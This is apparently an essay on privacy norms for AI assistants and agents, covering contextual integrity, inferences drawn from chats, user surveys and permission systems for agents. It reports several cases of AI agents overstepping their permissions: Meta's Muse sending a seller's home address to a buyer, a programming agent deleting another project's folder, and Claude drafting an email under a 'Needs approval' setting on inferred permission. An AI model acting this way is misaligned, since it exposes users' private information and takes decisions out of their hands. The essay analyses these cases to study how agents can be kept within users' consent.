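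Nissenbaum illustrates this problem with a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him was a murderer. Another guest then greets the priest and says he was the priest's first penitent. Anyone who hears both remarks knows the guest is a murderer, although neither man has said so. Nissenbaum compares such reasoning to a food chain, in which higher-order information feeds on lower-order information.

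Nissenbaum rejects companies' common assumption that the norms for a piece of information also cover whatever they derive from it. On that assumption, if Target may keep a record of the vitamins and lotion a customer buys, it may treat her pregnancy the same way. But a sound inference shows only that a conclusion is likely to be true, not that the company should have it. If the norms let a social network learn a user's sexual orientation only when she posts it, the network still breaks them by working it out from her list of friends. Nissenbaum's analogy is a fertiliser bomb, which nobody would defend by pointing out that its ingredients are harmless.

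One way to apply this is to treat every inference as a flow of information. The company now has information about Alice's health, so we ask whether the norms would have let it obtain that information in the ordinary way. This lets us apply long-standing norms about health directly, but it also rules out harmless inferences. When the assistant gathers from Alice's message that she feels too ill to write much and suggests a shorter email, it has inferred something about her health that she did not state. The doctor in Mainz's example, who hears the word "dialysis" and thinks of kidneys, also infers something unstated.

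Monteiro and colleagues suggest separate norms for forming an inference, keeping it and passing it on. For instance, the assistant may infer that Alice feels ill today, but has no reason to keep that conclusion next month or to give it to anyone else. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "weak access", in which a machine merely acquires information, from "strong access", in which someone perceives or understands it. This distinction supports being more lenient about forming inferences than about keeping or sharing them. Weak access can still hurt people, for example if software uses the information to reject a mortgage application, but the harm comes from what happens after the inference. The paper leaves open whether AI systems are capable of strong access. If they are, forming an inference could matter in itself.

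Separate norms for forming and keeping inferences also have problems. A norm about forming them is hard to enforce, because a language model can take Alice's illness into account in its reply without writing "chronic illness" anywhere. Unless the norm about keeping them also covers the two remarks, a company can easily evade it by deleting the conclusion and later using its model to draw the same conclusion from the remarks.

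Nissenbaum accepts that restrictions can move down the chain in this way. The United States tightened its rules on Social Security numbers once it became clear how much fraud the numbers made possible. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how American intelligence agencies used records of who had phoned whom, many people wanted limits on those records as well as on the content of calls. Social Security numbers and phone records are each a single, identifiable kind of data. But almost any remark can contribute to an inference about health, so a company could follow such a rule only by keeping ordinary chats briefly or storing them separately.

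The two approaches are more compatible than they first seem. Keeping an inferred fact makes it available to the company's future systems, and passing it on is an ordinary flow, so the five parameters apply to both, with the inferred fact as the information type. Only forming the inference needs a separate norm. A reasonable one would let the assistant infer whatever it needs to do what the user asked. Dougherty's principle would place roughly the same inferences within the scope of the user's consent.

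Another difficulty is that some inferred categories have no established norms. Nissenbaum's example is "rural everlasting", a label data brokers invented for older, less educated rural people with little money. A company could similarly store "comfort-first traveller" instead of "chronic illness", even if the traveller label happened to pick out mostly people who are ill. Nissenbaum rejects a sharp line between invented and natural categories, because companies use both to single people out for different treatment. By that reasoning, the traveller label should fall under the norms for health information if it indicates illness.

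People may also judge conclusions about the present differently from predictions. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises a survey in which Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi showed 598 people scenarios where advertisers, government agencies, technology firms or medical teams received AI-generated information about someone. Respondents found it more appropriate to share conclusions about the person's present or near future than predictions about the distant future, especially when these concerned identity or major life events. The five parameters do not include this difference in time, although one could treat a prediction as a separate type of information.

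### What users accept when they see the inferences

Norms depend partly on what people expect, and most users have never seen what a model can infer about them. Monteiro and colleagues therefore built the Reflective Layer, a research tool that draws inferences from a person's exported ChatGPT history and links each one to the messages it was based on. The 18 ChatGPT users mentioned earlier tried it in sessions of about 90 minutes. They browsed the inferences for around 15 minutes, then each rated up to 12, for a total of 215. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed them and had them draw diagrams of who should have access to what.

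Most inferences did not bother participants, who rated their comfort at 3.97 on average on a scale from 1 to 5 and reported far more interest than distress. One compared the experience to reading a journal. Yet 14 of the 18 rated their comfort with at least one inference at 1 or 2. One woman was shaken by a conclusion about how she had persevered through a period of caregiving and intensive study, because she had not realised how much she had told OpenAI.

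Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them. The 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising and 4.82 for the 82 that scored lowest on both counts. When an inference was surprising as well as intrusive, participants' objection shifted from what the system knew to how it could have known it. This fits contextual integrity, in which expectations matter as well as sensitivity. It also suggests that a company could easily reduce discomfort by making its inferences familiar, without giving people any more protection.

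Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate but considered 23 of them not useful for the system to know. The most common reason, given by 12 of the 18 participants, was that an inference came from outside what they saw as their main use of ChatGPT. One participant who used it mostly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Others objected when the system did not account for why they had typed something. For example, one had brainstormed for a class called "acting for business", and the system recorded an interest in acting.

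The largest difference in the ratings of acceptable use concerned who would use an inference:

| Use of the inference | Average comfort (1 to 5) | For inferences about relationships | For inferences about interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves future conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers target advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Third-party tools act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

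Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy were fairly comfortable with use by the platform, at 3.56. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the platform but had not agreed to involve advertisers or outside tools. One described having "consented and signed away that violation" in return for help with emails. Consent mattered to these users as agreement with a particular recipient for a recognisable purpose. Several also wanted conclusions useful for only one task to expire after it.

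These results are suggestive at best. The 18 participants were mostly young and very familiar with AI, and 15 of them used language models daily. They were also willing to run their whole chat history through a research tool, which more private people might refuse to do. The tool shows what a system could infer, not what OpenAI infers or stores. To judge which inferences were sensitive, the tool used a model prompted to reason about context and norms, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, warn that such work often uses the theory's vocabulary without following its basic tenets.

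The comparison between uses is hard to interpret because each question combined a recipient with a purpose. The gap between 3.75 and 2.58 could reflect dislike of advertisers, of advertising, or of both. About half of the participants found third-party tools that act for them too abstract to distinguish from advertising, and 137 of the 215 inferences received the same rating for both uses. The figure of 2.34 is therefore poor evidence of how people will feel about such tools after using them for a while.

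### A larger survey that seems to disagree

Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). Of these users, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents ranked the conversations as more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than phone calls. Yet 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, and 35% had discussed their finances with it.

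Tran and colleagues describe this as a stark disconnect between concern and behaviour. Contextual integrity suggests a more charitable reading, since people tell their doctors highly sensitive things because they expect confidentiality. That expectation can only partly explain the behaviour, however. Respondents' average agreement that their chats would stay private was 40 out of 100, so many confided in ChatGPT without expecting confidentiality.

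Each respondent then judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven features, including the recipient, the purpose, the topic, and whether the user had consented. Overall approval was low, at 37.6 out of 100. The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference. Approval was about the same for a hospital as for an insurance company, and for research on the risks of AI as for advertising. It fell by about four points if nobody had told the user about the collection, by two if personal details were left in the text, and by just over one if the conversations were not anonymised.

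Tran and colleagues found that respondents minded when the user had not been told, but their figures give no sign that asking the user in advance raised approval further. Approval was only 0.4 points lower when the user had been informed but not asked than when the user had been asked in advance, a difference well within chance. The figures therefore support a weaker claim than their conclusion that informed consent matters.

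This result may be compatible with Nissenbaum and the Reflective Layer study, even though the recipient seemed so important there. Every scenario in the survey began with the user's conversations being shared with some organisation, and none asked about ChatGPT using them only to improve its own answers to that user. If people mainly distinguish between the service they chose and everyone else, they will treat all outside recipients much alike, as Monteiro and colleagues' participants did with advertisers and outside tools. The method may also have contributed, because someone who reads 30 scenarios with seven changing details each may stop paying attention to most of the details.

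Another part of the survey does show that the setting matters. Respondents were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers (63 out of 100), neutral about using it to improve search results (48), and opposed to using it to make their social media posts more popular (27). The benefits also differed, so the setting may not explain the whole drop in willingness. The sample had more men, Democrats and graduates than the US population, and all the questions were hypothetical.

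### One assistant, many settings

Applying contextual integrity requires knowing which setting a flow of information belongs to, which is hard when people use one assistant for everything. Alice's email concerns both her health and her job, and her next message may be about her marriage. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis argues that the parties to a lawsuit will describe the setting in whatever way suits them. Defenders of the theory have compared searching on Google to doing research in a public library, which keeps its readers' records confidential, but Google would rather describe its users as consumers. The library comparison could also be used to justify less privacy. Diamantis had to show a driving licence to register at a library, so if Google is like a library, perhaps it may demand identification before every search.

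In Nissenbaum's theory, a setting consists of roles and purposes, and a new practice inherits an old norm only if the norm still serves its purpose. This explains the library example, since a library needs to know who has its books and a search engine, which lends nothing, has no such need. Nissenbaum also warns against thinking of settings as places. On her view, there need not be a "chatbot setting", and health information can remain health information wherever Alice types it.

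This helps less with the recipient. Medical norms bind doctors, and an assistant is not a doctor, a friend or a secretary, though people use it as all three. Register and colleagues list new kinds of recipient among the ways AI disrupts information flows. An assistant's fluent, humanlike conversation can lead people to confide in it as they would in a friend, but unlike a friend, it stores and analyses everything for a company. A cautious provider could use each fact only for the kind of task it was shared for, as the participant who used ChatGPT for work wanted. That would make the assistant somewhat less useful, since Alice might be glad if it took her illness into account when planning a holiday. The provider could let her choose this for holidays without also making her illness available whenever she drafts a work email.

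### Norms that are still forming

People have used assistants like ChatGPT for only about four years, so there may be no established norms to compare them with. Nissenbaum has come to think that an evaluator does not need an old practice for comparison, and can describe the new flow by the five parameters and then consider interests, values and purposes directly. The method can therefore still be used, but without an established norm, no side starts with a presumption in its favour, and the result depends entirely on a judgement about values.

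Diamantis thinks such judgements will favour companies, because nobody has ranked the relevant values, which include freedom, efficiency and security, and the side with the better lawyers can usually find one that supports it. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, however, Nissenbaum says that she aims less to lay down explicit rules than to give the reasons behind them. A legislature could use those reasons to write a specific rule, such as a ban on selling conclusions about people's health drawn from their chats, which a judge would then only have to apply.

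Gradual change is a more serious problem. If companies loosen their practices in small steps, users get used to each one and judge the next against it. Training on consumers' chats by default may already be an example, now that Anthropic has joined the other major providers in doing it. Someone judging by current practice in 2027 would find nothing unusual about it. Diamantis quotes Nissenbaum's admission that the theory seems to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice", and her hope that the structure of social settings will be robust enough to prevent such shifts.

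Diamantis suggests that a fixed standard such as consent is less vulnerable. But on Dougherty's account, the scope of consent also shifts with what people expect, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Diamantis also concedes that every rival theory may be worse.

Two reasons suggest that norms will not simply follow practice. First, in Shore Ingber and Andalibi's survey, people who felt more resigned about their digital privacy rated the sharing of AI-generated information as less appropriate. They had given up on preventing it but did not approve of it. Second, an evaluator can add a test that does not depend on expectations. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report a proposal by the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe to combine contextual integrity with data minimisation, the GDPR principle that companies should collect only what they need for a stated purpose. Apthorpe worries about "context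 gaming", in which companies manipulate what users expect. A company might persuade Alice that health profiles are normal, but that would not make one necessary for writing an email. Data minimisation has the opposite weakness, because a company can define its purpose so broadly that it needs everything. In that case, users' expectations provide the check.

### Norms that are unfair

Some established norms deserve no benefit of the doubt, because powerful people may have shaped them and the people those norms harm may have had no say. Diamantis cites Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that an analysis based on norms overlooks the privacy needs of vulnerable groups, and Ibo van de Poel, who points out that a technology can reinforce an injustice without breaking any norm.

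Nissenbaum starts by favouring established norms because she presumes that they reflect a settled compromise between many interests. She grants that critics may call this naive, but hopes that careful evaluation will expose unfair conventions as well as useful ones. An evaluator can criticise old norms by appealing to interests, values and purposes. But in the original procedure, the evaluation begins only when a practice departs from the norm. Suppose Alice's employer has always made staff disclose a diagnosis to get sick leave, and now has an AI assistant collect it. The sender, recipient, information type and condition are unchanged, so nothing would prompt an evaluation of the demand, even if it had always been unfair.

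## Giving permission to agents, and letting agents give it

An assistant that helps Alice with an email needs only what she tells it. An agent also acts for her, for example by sending messages or buying things, so it needs her permission to act and often access to her accounts. Many of its actions also share information about her with someone new.

### One instruction, many acts

Suppose Alice tells an agent to "book my trip". *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes what follows a similar request to book a flight. The agent picks a tool, meaning an outside program it can use, such as a travel reservation service. It works out what information the tool needs and plans how to search for flights, enter payment details and complete the booking. It may take the dates from the request and the user's name and date of birth from memory,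 then use the user's credit card. A malicious or badly written tool may ask for more, such as a passport number for a domestic flight. Alice's agent might also open her calendar to check the dates, find a clinic appointment there, and choose a seat near the toilets because she once asked about them.

A phone app can ask for permission when someone installs it or when it first needs the user's location, because its developer knows in advance which few resources it will use. An agent chooses its steps as it works, partly based on what it finds, so nobody can list them beforehand. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) adds that responsibility becomes harder to trace with each step, since different companies may supply the model, the tools and the memory.

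On Dougherty's account of scope, Alice's instruction permits the agent to pay a normal fare, because the instruction is good evidence that she intends this. It does not permit the agent to read her bank statements to guess her budget. Many other steps are less clear. In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), Muse agreed a price with a buyer, sent him Robb's address and, when he arrived, told him Robb was there, all without Robb's knowledge. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but says he never allowed Muse to share it. Sood's *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded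 its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had.

A pickup address is only useful if a buyer eventually gets it, so entering one is fair evidence that Robb meant some buyer to have it, but poor evidence that he meant a stranger to come to his home at a time he didn't know about. Muse could have found out what he meant by asking him one question.

### Asking every time

The simplest safeguard is for the agent to ask before every action. Alice can then stop any step she dislikes, but having to review every step removes much of the reason to use an agent.

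People who use agents for programming have the most experience with giving them permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. Prompts like these take up users' attention but give them almost no control. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains.

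For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. If Alice rejects a payment for a ticket, she may object to that ticket or to the agent paying for anything.

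### From tools to boundaries

Many agents offer an "Always Allow" button, which usually covers a whole tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent search a sales folder for prices and clicks "Always Allow" to avoid further prompts. Later the agent uses the same tool to search her entire home directory without prompting her. Likewise, permission to use an email tool covers every recipient and attachment. Users see fewer prompts, but they give up control over the details most likely to matter.

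Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a system that asks for permission within a boundary. It describes each action by four features: where the input comes from (*l*ᵢ), where the output goes (*l*ₒ), how sensitive the data is (τ), and whether the action reads, changes or deletes something (*E*). Each feature has narrower and broader values. If φ is the new action and φ′ is an earlier permission, ConLeash lets the action go ahead when

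φ ⊑ φ′

which means that φ is no broader than φ′ on any of the four features. Permission to read files in the sales folder therefore covers another reading there, but not a deletion, and not a reading elsewhere. When an action crosses the boundary, ConLeash asks again and offers permissions of different breadths. Users can also set absolute rules in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside a project to external recipients. A language model translates each action into the four features, and fixed rules then make the decision, so a bad translation can still lead to a wrong answer.

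Li and colleagues tried ConLeash with 16 people recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn. In a screening questionnaire, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. These are self-reports, and some of the 13 may do it only occasionally, because the possible answers included "sometimes".

Each participant then supervised three recorded tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary interface that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" for each tool. In four of the six tasks, the agent started on the user's request and then went beyond it, for example by emailing confidential revenue figures to outsiders. Li and colleagues varied which interface came first and which tasks each one covered. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary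 interface. They were also more confident with ConLeash that later actions would stay within what they had intended (median 5 out of 5, against 3), and 15 of the 16 preferred it.

People used scoped permissions more and liked them more. The comparison is weaker evidence about safety, because a lasting permission is only as safe as the boundary someone chooses. Also, people who said in the questionnaire that they often dismissed prompts with "Always Allow" rarely did so while a researcher watched on a video call, so they may be less careful when they are busy at work.

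In three further tasks with a live agent, participants wrote 48 rules of their own, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45. It failed on vague rules such as "don't touch my photos". A person would probably understand that rule but might still wonder whether copying a photo counts as touching it.

### Rules written in advance

Instead of setting boundaries as they go, people might write all their rules before the agent starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this approach with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

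One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model referred to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Who decides when to ask | Prompts per person | Time spent (seconds) | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
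| Nobody; the agent always asks | 18.0 | 142 | 60% |
| A model | 10.0 | 120 | 54% |
| The user, through four rules | 10.9 | 129 | 40% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision. When the agent then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that the dangerous cases were covered. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules.

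"Ask" was a sensible answer to such broad questions. Someone who wants an agent to book a taxi can't tell it never to spend money, and few people would let it spend without limit. ConLeash prompts the user when a particular file or recipient is involved, which makes it much easier to give a narrow but lasting answer. The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they favour setting boundaries during the task.

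Someone who reads that the agent is about to buy a $25 lounge pass and clicks "allow" has consented to the purchase, even though she never asked for one. So Yan's results do not show that the agent wronged people in 60% of these cases. But people's decisions were not very settled. Even in the group that decided on every action, the outcomes matched the preferences people had given a few minutes earlier only 75% of the time.

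### Letting a model decide when to ask

A model that filters requests can save the user more attention than rules can, but she then depends on its judgement of what she would want to know about. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from developers' agents, containing 1,435 tool uses, through the "Auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In this mode, a model judges whether each action is safe. It approved 1,428 of the actions and caught six of the 291 that went outside what the user had previously allowed, whereas ConLeash caught 278.

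The comparison favours ConLeash because Li and colleagues used ConLeash's definition of a boundary to identify the 291 cases. They also acknowledge that Auto mode has a different purpose, to stop inherently dangerous actions. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another project. Auto mode allowed this because deleting a local file is ordinary for a programming agent. Whether the deletion was acceptable depended on what the user had agreed to, which Auto mode did not track.

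A model can also look specifically for private information. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people used an agent that spoke for them in a group chat, with software playing either colleagues discussing work or relatives discussing a holiday. Participants first supplied real information about themselves, including things they did not want the others in the chat to know.

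The experiment varied how much of the participant's information the agent had and how independently it acted. The agent had all of the information, only the part that was not sensitive, or none. It needed approval for every message, needed approval only when a detector found potentially sensitive information, or sent everything without approval. Each of the nine combinations had 50 participants.

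Participants were most worried about privacy, and trusted the agent least, when it had all their information. This effect was weaker if the agent asked for approval only on sensitive messages. People with this kind of agent also felt more in control than those who approved every message, although they made fewer decisions. One plausible reason is that constant requests become a chore and feel less like a choice than an occasional request at the right moment.

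Users can feel in control of an agent without being in control of it. Among participants whose agent had all their information, 68% of those with the selective agent noticed that it had revealed something sensitive, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those whose agent never asked. With 50 people in each group, the gap between 68% and 62% is three people, which could easily be chance. The detector also missed about 16% of the messages that contained sensitive information. A user who trusts such an agent because it asks at sensible moments has no way to notice when it fails to ask but should.

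### What current products offer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, along with 21 systems that researchers and developers had proposed. It found that the products tended towards extremes, either prompting users frequently or making automatic decisions that users could barely see or influence.

ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval each time an action required permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. They could not set any permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controls, and the agent opened Gmail in it without asking. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, was more transparent because its automatic reviewer was off by default and users could turn it on or off, though only for all the tools in a session at once.

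Anthropic's Claude let users mark a tool as "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Even under "Needs approval", it once created an email draft without asking. When Michael and Roesner asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. Even if that was a reasonable reading of the request, someone who chooses "Needs approval" has asked to decide for herself, and "Blocked" was the only setting that guaranteed Claude wouldn't use a tool without her approval.

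Withdrawing permission was also difficult. Once users had given Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, they could not revoke it within the app, and old sessions still had access when reopened. The academic proposals were worse, as only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. When users cannot revoke a permission, granting it commits them to much more than a click suggests. The products may have improved since June.

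### Steps that add up

Even a user who reads every prompt can end up with a result she would have refused, because approving each step is not the same as approving what the steps do together. Suppose Alice lets the agent summarise her calendar, and later lets it send the summary to a colleague so that they can agree on dates. She judges each step by what she knows about the others, so she may approve sending the summary without knowing that it mentions her Tuesday visits to a clinic. The agent would then disclose something she wanted to keep from the colleague, through two steps that she approved. In the same way, Alice's two harmless remarks to the assistant could together reveal an illness.

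*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the full invoices, and the permission prompt doesn't show this.

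In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the forbidden requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. A fourth version presented the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in plain words. People approved 24% with this version. The extra information fairly clearly helped, but the improvement from 33% to 24% may be due to chance, because the estimated fall of 7.9 percentage points had a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8.

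People also took longer to decide with the better prompts. The median was 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the best version. At 33 seconds each, the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day would take about ten minutes to review, whereas Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each. People could review a few actions a day this carefully, but not every step an agent takes.

Software can help enforce permissions by tracking where information came from. If an agent copies a private file, compresses it and attaches it to an email, ConLeash keeps the label "sensitive" on each version and can block the email. This works better for files than for what an agent has learned. A model that has read about Alice's clinic may choose dates that avoid Tuesdays, and no label will show how much a colleague could infer from the dates.

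### When agents pass a task on

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents, and a permission can lose precision each time. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) gives an example with household robots. A resident tells the main robot to "keep the house tidy", which asks a kitchen robot to clean the kitchen and to work with a delivery robot to get rid of expired food. Each instruction is a reasonable reading of the one before, but few people who ask for a tidy house mean to let a robot throw away their belongings.

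According to Haklidir, later agents often don't know the conditions and preferences that came with the original permission. The person may also have changed her mind since giving it, and each agent has to interpret vague words again. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each agent has a 90% chance of passing on Alice's condition "don't tell anyone why I'm travelling", independently of the others. The chance that the condition survives five hand-overs is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so a chain of fairly reliable agents can be unreliable as a whole.

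Haklidir proposes to measure how far a chain has strayed from the original permission:

scope creep = 1 − |*C*ₙ ∩ *S*₀| / |*C*ₙ|

*S*₀ is the set of actions that the person originally permitted, and *C*ₙ is the set that the last agent in the chain treats as permitted. If the last agent believes it may do ten things and the person permitted only seven of them, the score is 0.3. Somebody has to decide what "keep the house tidy" permits before anyone can count the actions in *S*₀. Haklidir has not tested the framework on real robots.

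Two of its rules would be useful even without a score. Agents may not pass on a permission unless the person has said they may, and they must check with her before doing anything irreversible. Haklidir regards physical irreversibility as what sets robots apart from software, but disclosures are irreversible too. If Robb cancels a sale, the buyer will still know his address.

### Software that consents for the user

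An agent could also answer the requests for consent that Alice receives from others. Freiberger (2026), in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, proposes one for websites. A new user would answer questions about how much she knows about privacy and how much effort she wants to spend on it. The agent might then accept analytics cookies on news sites for someone unconcerned about privacy, but refuse all third-party tracking for someone with strict views. It would read each site's policy and compare the proposed flows of data with the user's profile and with the norms of the setting, as in Nissenbaum's theory. If the policy were ambiguous or the risk high, it would explain the problem and leave the decision to her. If even the minimum consent seemed too risky, it would recommend another site. She could review and reverse the agent's choices.

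Such an agent would handle the many cookie banners more flexibly than a single browser setting, and would leave Alice to decide only the requests that need her attention. It would also have to store a detailed picture of her attitudes and habits, which Freiberger wants to keep on Alice's own device. The proposal is only a sketch, and nobody has yet shown that the agent would refer the right requests to her.

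Freiberger calls the agent a decision-support tool rather than a legal proxy, because the GDPR requires consent to be "freely given" and "specific". That description fits an agent that advises a user, but it is harder to apply to one that clicks "accept" on a site the user has never seen, because the user's only decision was to fill in a general profile.

An agent needs little authority to refuse for Alice, because a refusal leaves her rights as they were, although she may lose access to something she wanted. Accepting waives a right, so the agent must get the authority from her. She can give it, just as she can ask a friend to sign for a parcel. If she tells the agent to accept analytics on news sites, it carries out her decision, but she may not have decided anything if it accepts because it calculates that she would probably agree.

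### Does an accurate prediction count as consent?

Such predictions are already fairly good. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people which information a future assistant could share in various situations, and trained a system to predict their answers. It was right 85.1% of the time, or 94.4% when limited to its highest-confidence predictions. Without any record of the person's earlier decisions, it was right 66.9% of the time.

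Wu and colleagues found that participants often gave an assistant more or less permission than was appropriate. A system trained on people's clicks to predict which permissions they would grant would learn these mistakes, along with any habit of clicking "allow" when tired. Even if it predicted a user's clicks perfectly, it could still be wrong about what they would choose if they understood the request and had time to think.

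Even if it predicted Alice's considered choice perfectly, the prediction would not be her consent, because consent is an act she has to perform. If she is certain that her neighbour would lend her his bicycle, she should still ask before taking it. He may not mind much if she doesn't, but he can fairly say that the decision was his.

Medicine has a long debate about predicting patients' choices, because some patients cannot choose for themselves. When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask her relatives what she would want. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' preferences correctly only about 68% of the time. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use surveys to find what treatment people with the patient's characteristics tend to want. Brian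 Earp and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a language model trained on the patient's own writing could make a more personal prediction.

The main argument for these predictors is that patients want treatment that fits their values, and a more accurate guess makes this more likely. A predictor could also spare relatives some of the distress of deciding alone. Critics reply that respect for autonomy involves more than getting the right result. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares the predictor to a court that convicts someone on statistics alone. Even if 80% of people like the patient would refuse a ventilator, that fact has little to do with her own reasons. Mainz, whose Inference Principle is very permissive about drawing conclusions, nonetheless objects that a patient may not want an algorithm to predict her wishes at all.

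There are good arguments for using a predictor when a patient is unconscious. Relatives who decide for her also rely on generalisations, and a model trained on what she wrote would reflect at least some of her reasons. Hospitals could ask people while they are well whether they would want a predictor used. Most importantly, she can't make the decision herself, so respecting her values may be the best anyone can do. But these arguments are about how to treat someone who cannot consent, and they don't show that the prediction is her consent. A surgeon who is 95% sure that a conscious patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her.

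Alice is conscious, so the agent can easily ask her about any one step. But asking about every step would defeat the purpose, because after the first hundred questions her answers would mean very little.

Prediction can help here without replacing her consent. The agent can predict which steps she is likely to object to and ask her about those. Its predictions can also be evidence of what she meant by an instruction she gave, if she knows that the agent uses her past choices in this way. On Dougherty's account, a hidden profile could hardly widen the scope of her consent, because she would have no reason to accept it as evidence.

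Alice could go further and tell the agent to proceed whenever it is confident that she would agree. Her instruction would then give the permission, and the agent would use its predictions only to apply it. She would need to know roughly how often those predictions are wrong. At 94.4% accuracy, 1,000 decisions would include about 56 mistakes. Alice might accept that rate for seats and departure times, where she can change the booking, but she has much less reason to accept it for decisions about who learns of her illness.

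## Duties that hold whatever the user has agreed to

Alice's consent to an assistant usually falls between full agreement and none. She clicked a button and knows roughly what the service does, but she can't foresee what a model will infer from her messages or where an agent will send the result. Privacy law generally treats consent like hers as either valid, which permits almost anything the terms mention, or invalid, which would mean many online services are breaking the law. Solove proposes a third category, murky consent, which counts but permits much less.

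### Weak consent, weak permission

Solove rejects two more obvious remedies. One is to abolish consent and let the government decide how companies may use personal data. But some people want to trade their data for discounts, let apps track their location, or use free services that make money from what they reveal. If the law overrode consent whenever people were badly informed, they would rarely be free to decide anything, and officials would have to rule on countless uses of data in advance.

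The other remedy is to ask for consent more carefully, which Solove thinks can make matters worse. When European websites introduced cookie banners, visitors clicked to make them go away. Companies then had a record of express consent, which might embolden them to do more with the data, whereas a company that relies on silence at least knows its position is weak. This part of the argument is speculative. Developers already train on consumers' chats by default, so a weak claim to consent does not seem to have made them cautious. Solove's main argument, that a click should not permit much if it reveals little about what someone wants, does not depend on this point.

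Users could revoke murky consent. It would also be invalid if the company obtained it improperly, thwarted people's reasonable expectations, put its own interests before theirs, or exposed them or society to unreasonable risk. In return, companies could ask for consent less often, because notice and a chance to opt out might be enough for low-risk uses.

### Advertising based on Alice's illness

Suppose Alice uses a free assistant whose provider has inferred that she has a chronic illness and wants to use this to choose advertisements. This is close to current practice, since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for some American users in February 2026. According to Christakis, OpenAI could select them using past chats and stored memories unless the user switched this off. OpenAI said that advertisers would not see conversations and that no advertisements would appear near sensitive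 topics such as health, but Christakis found no clear commitment to keep sensitive information out of advertising profiles altogether. A provider could keep advertisements away from conversations about health and still use Alice's illness to show her an advertisement for a bowel remedy when she asks for a recipe.

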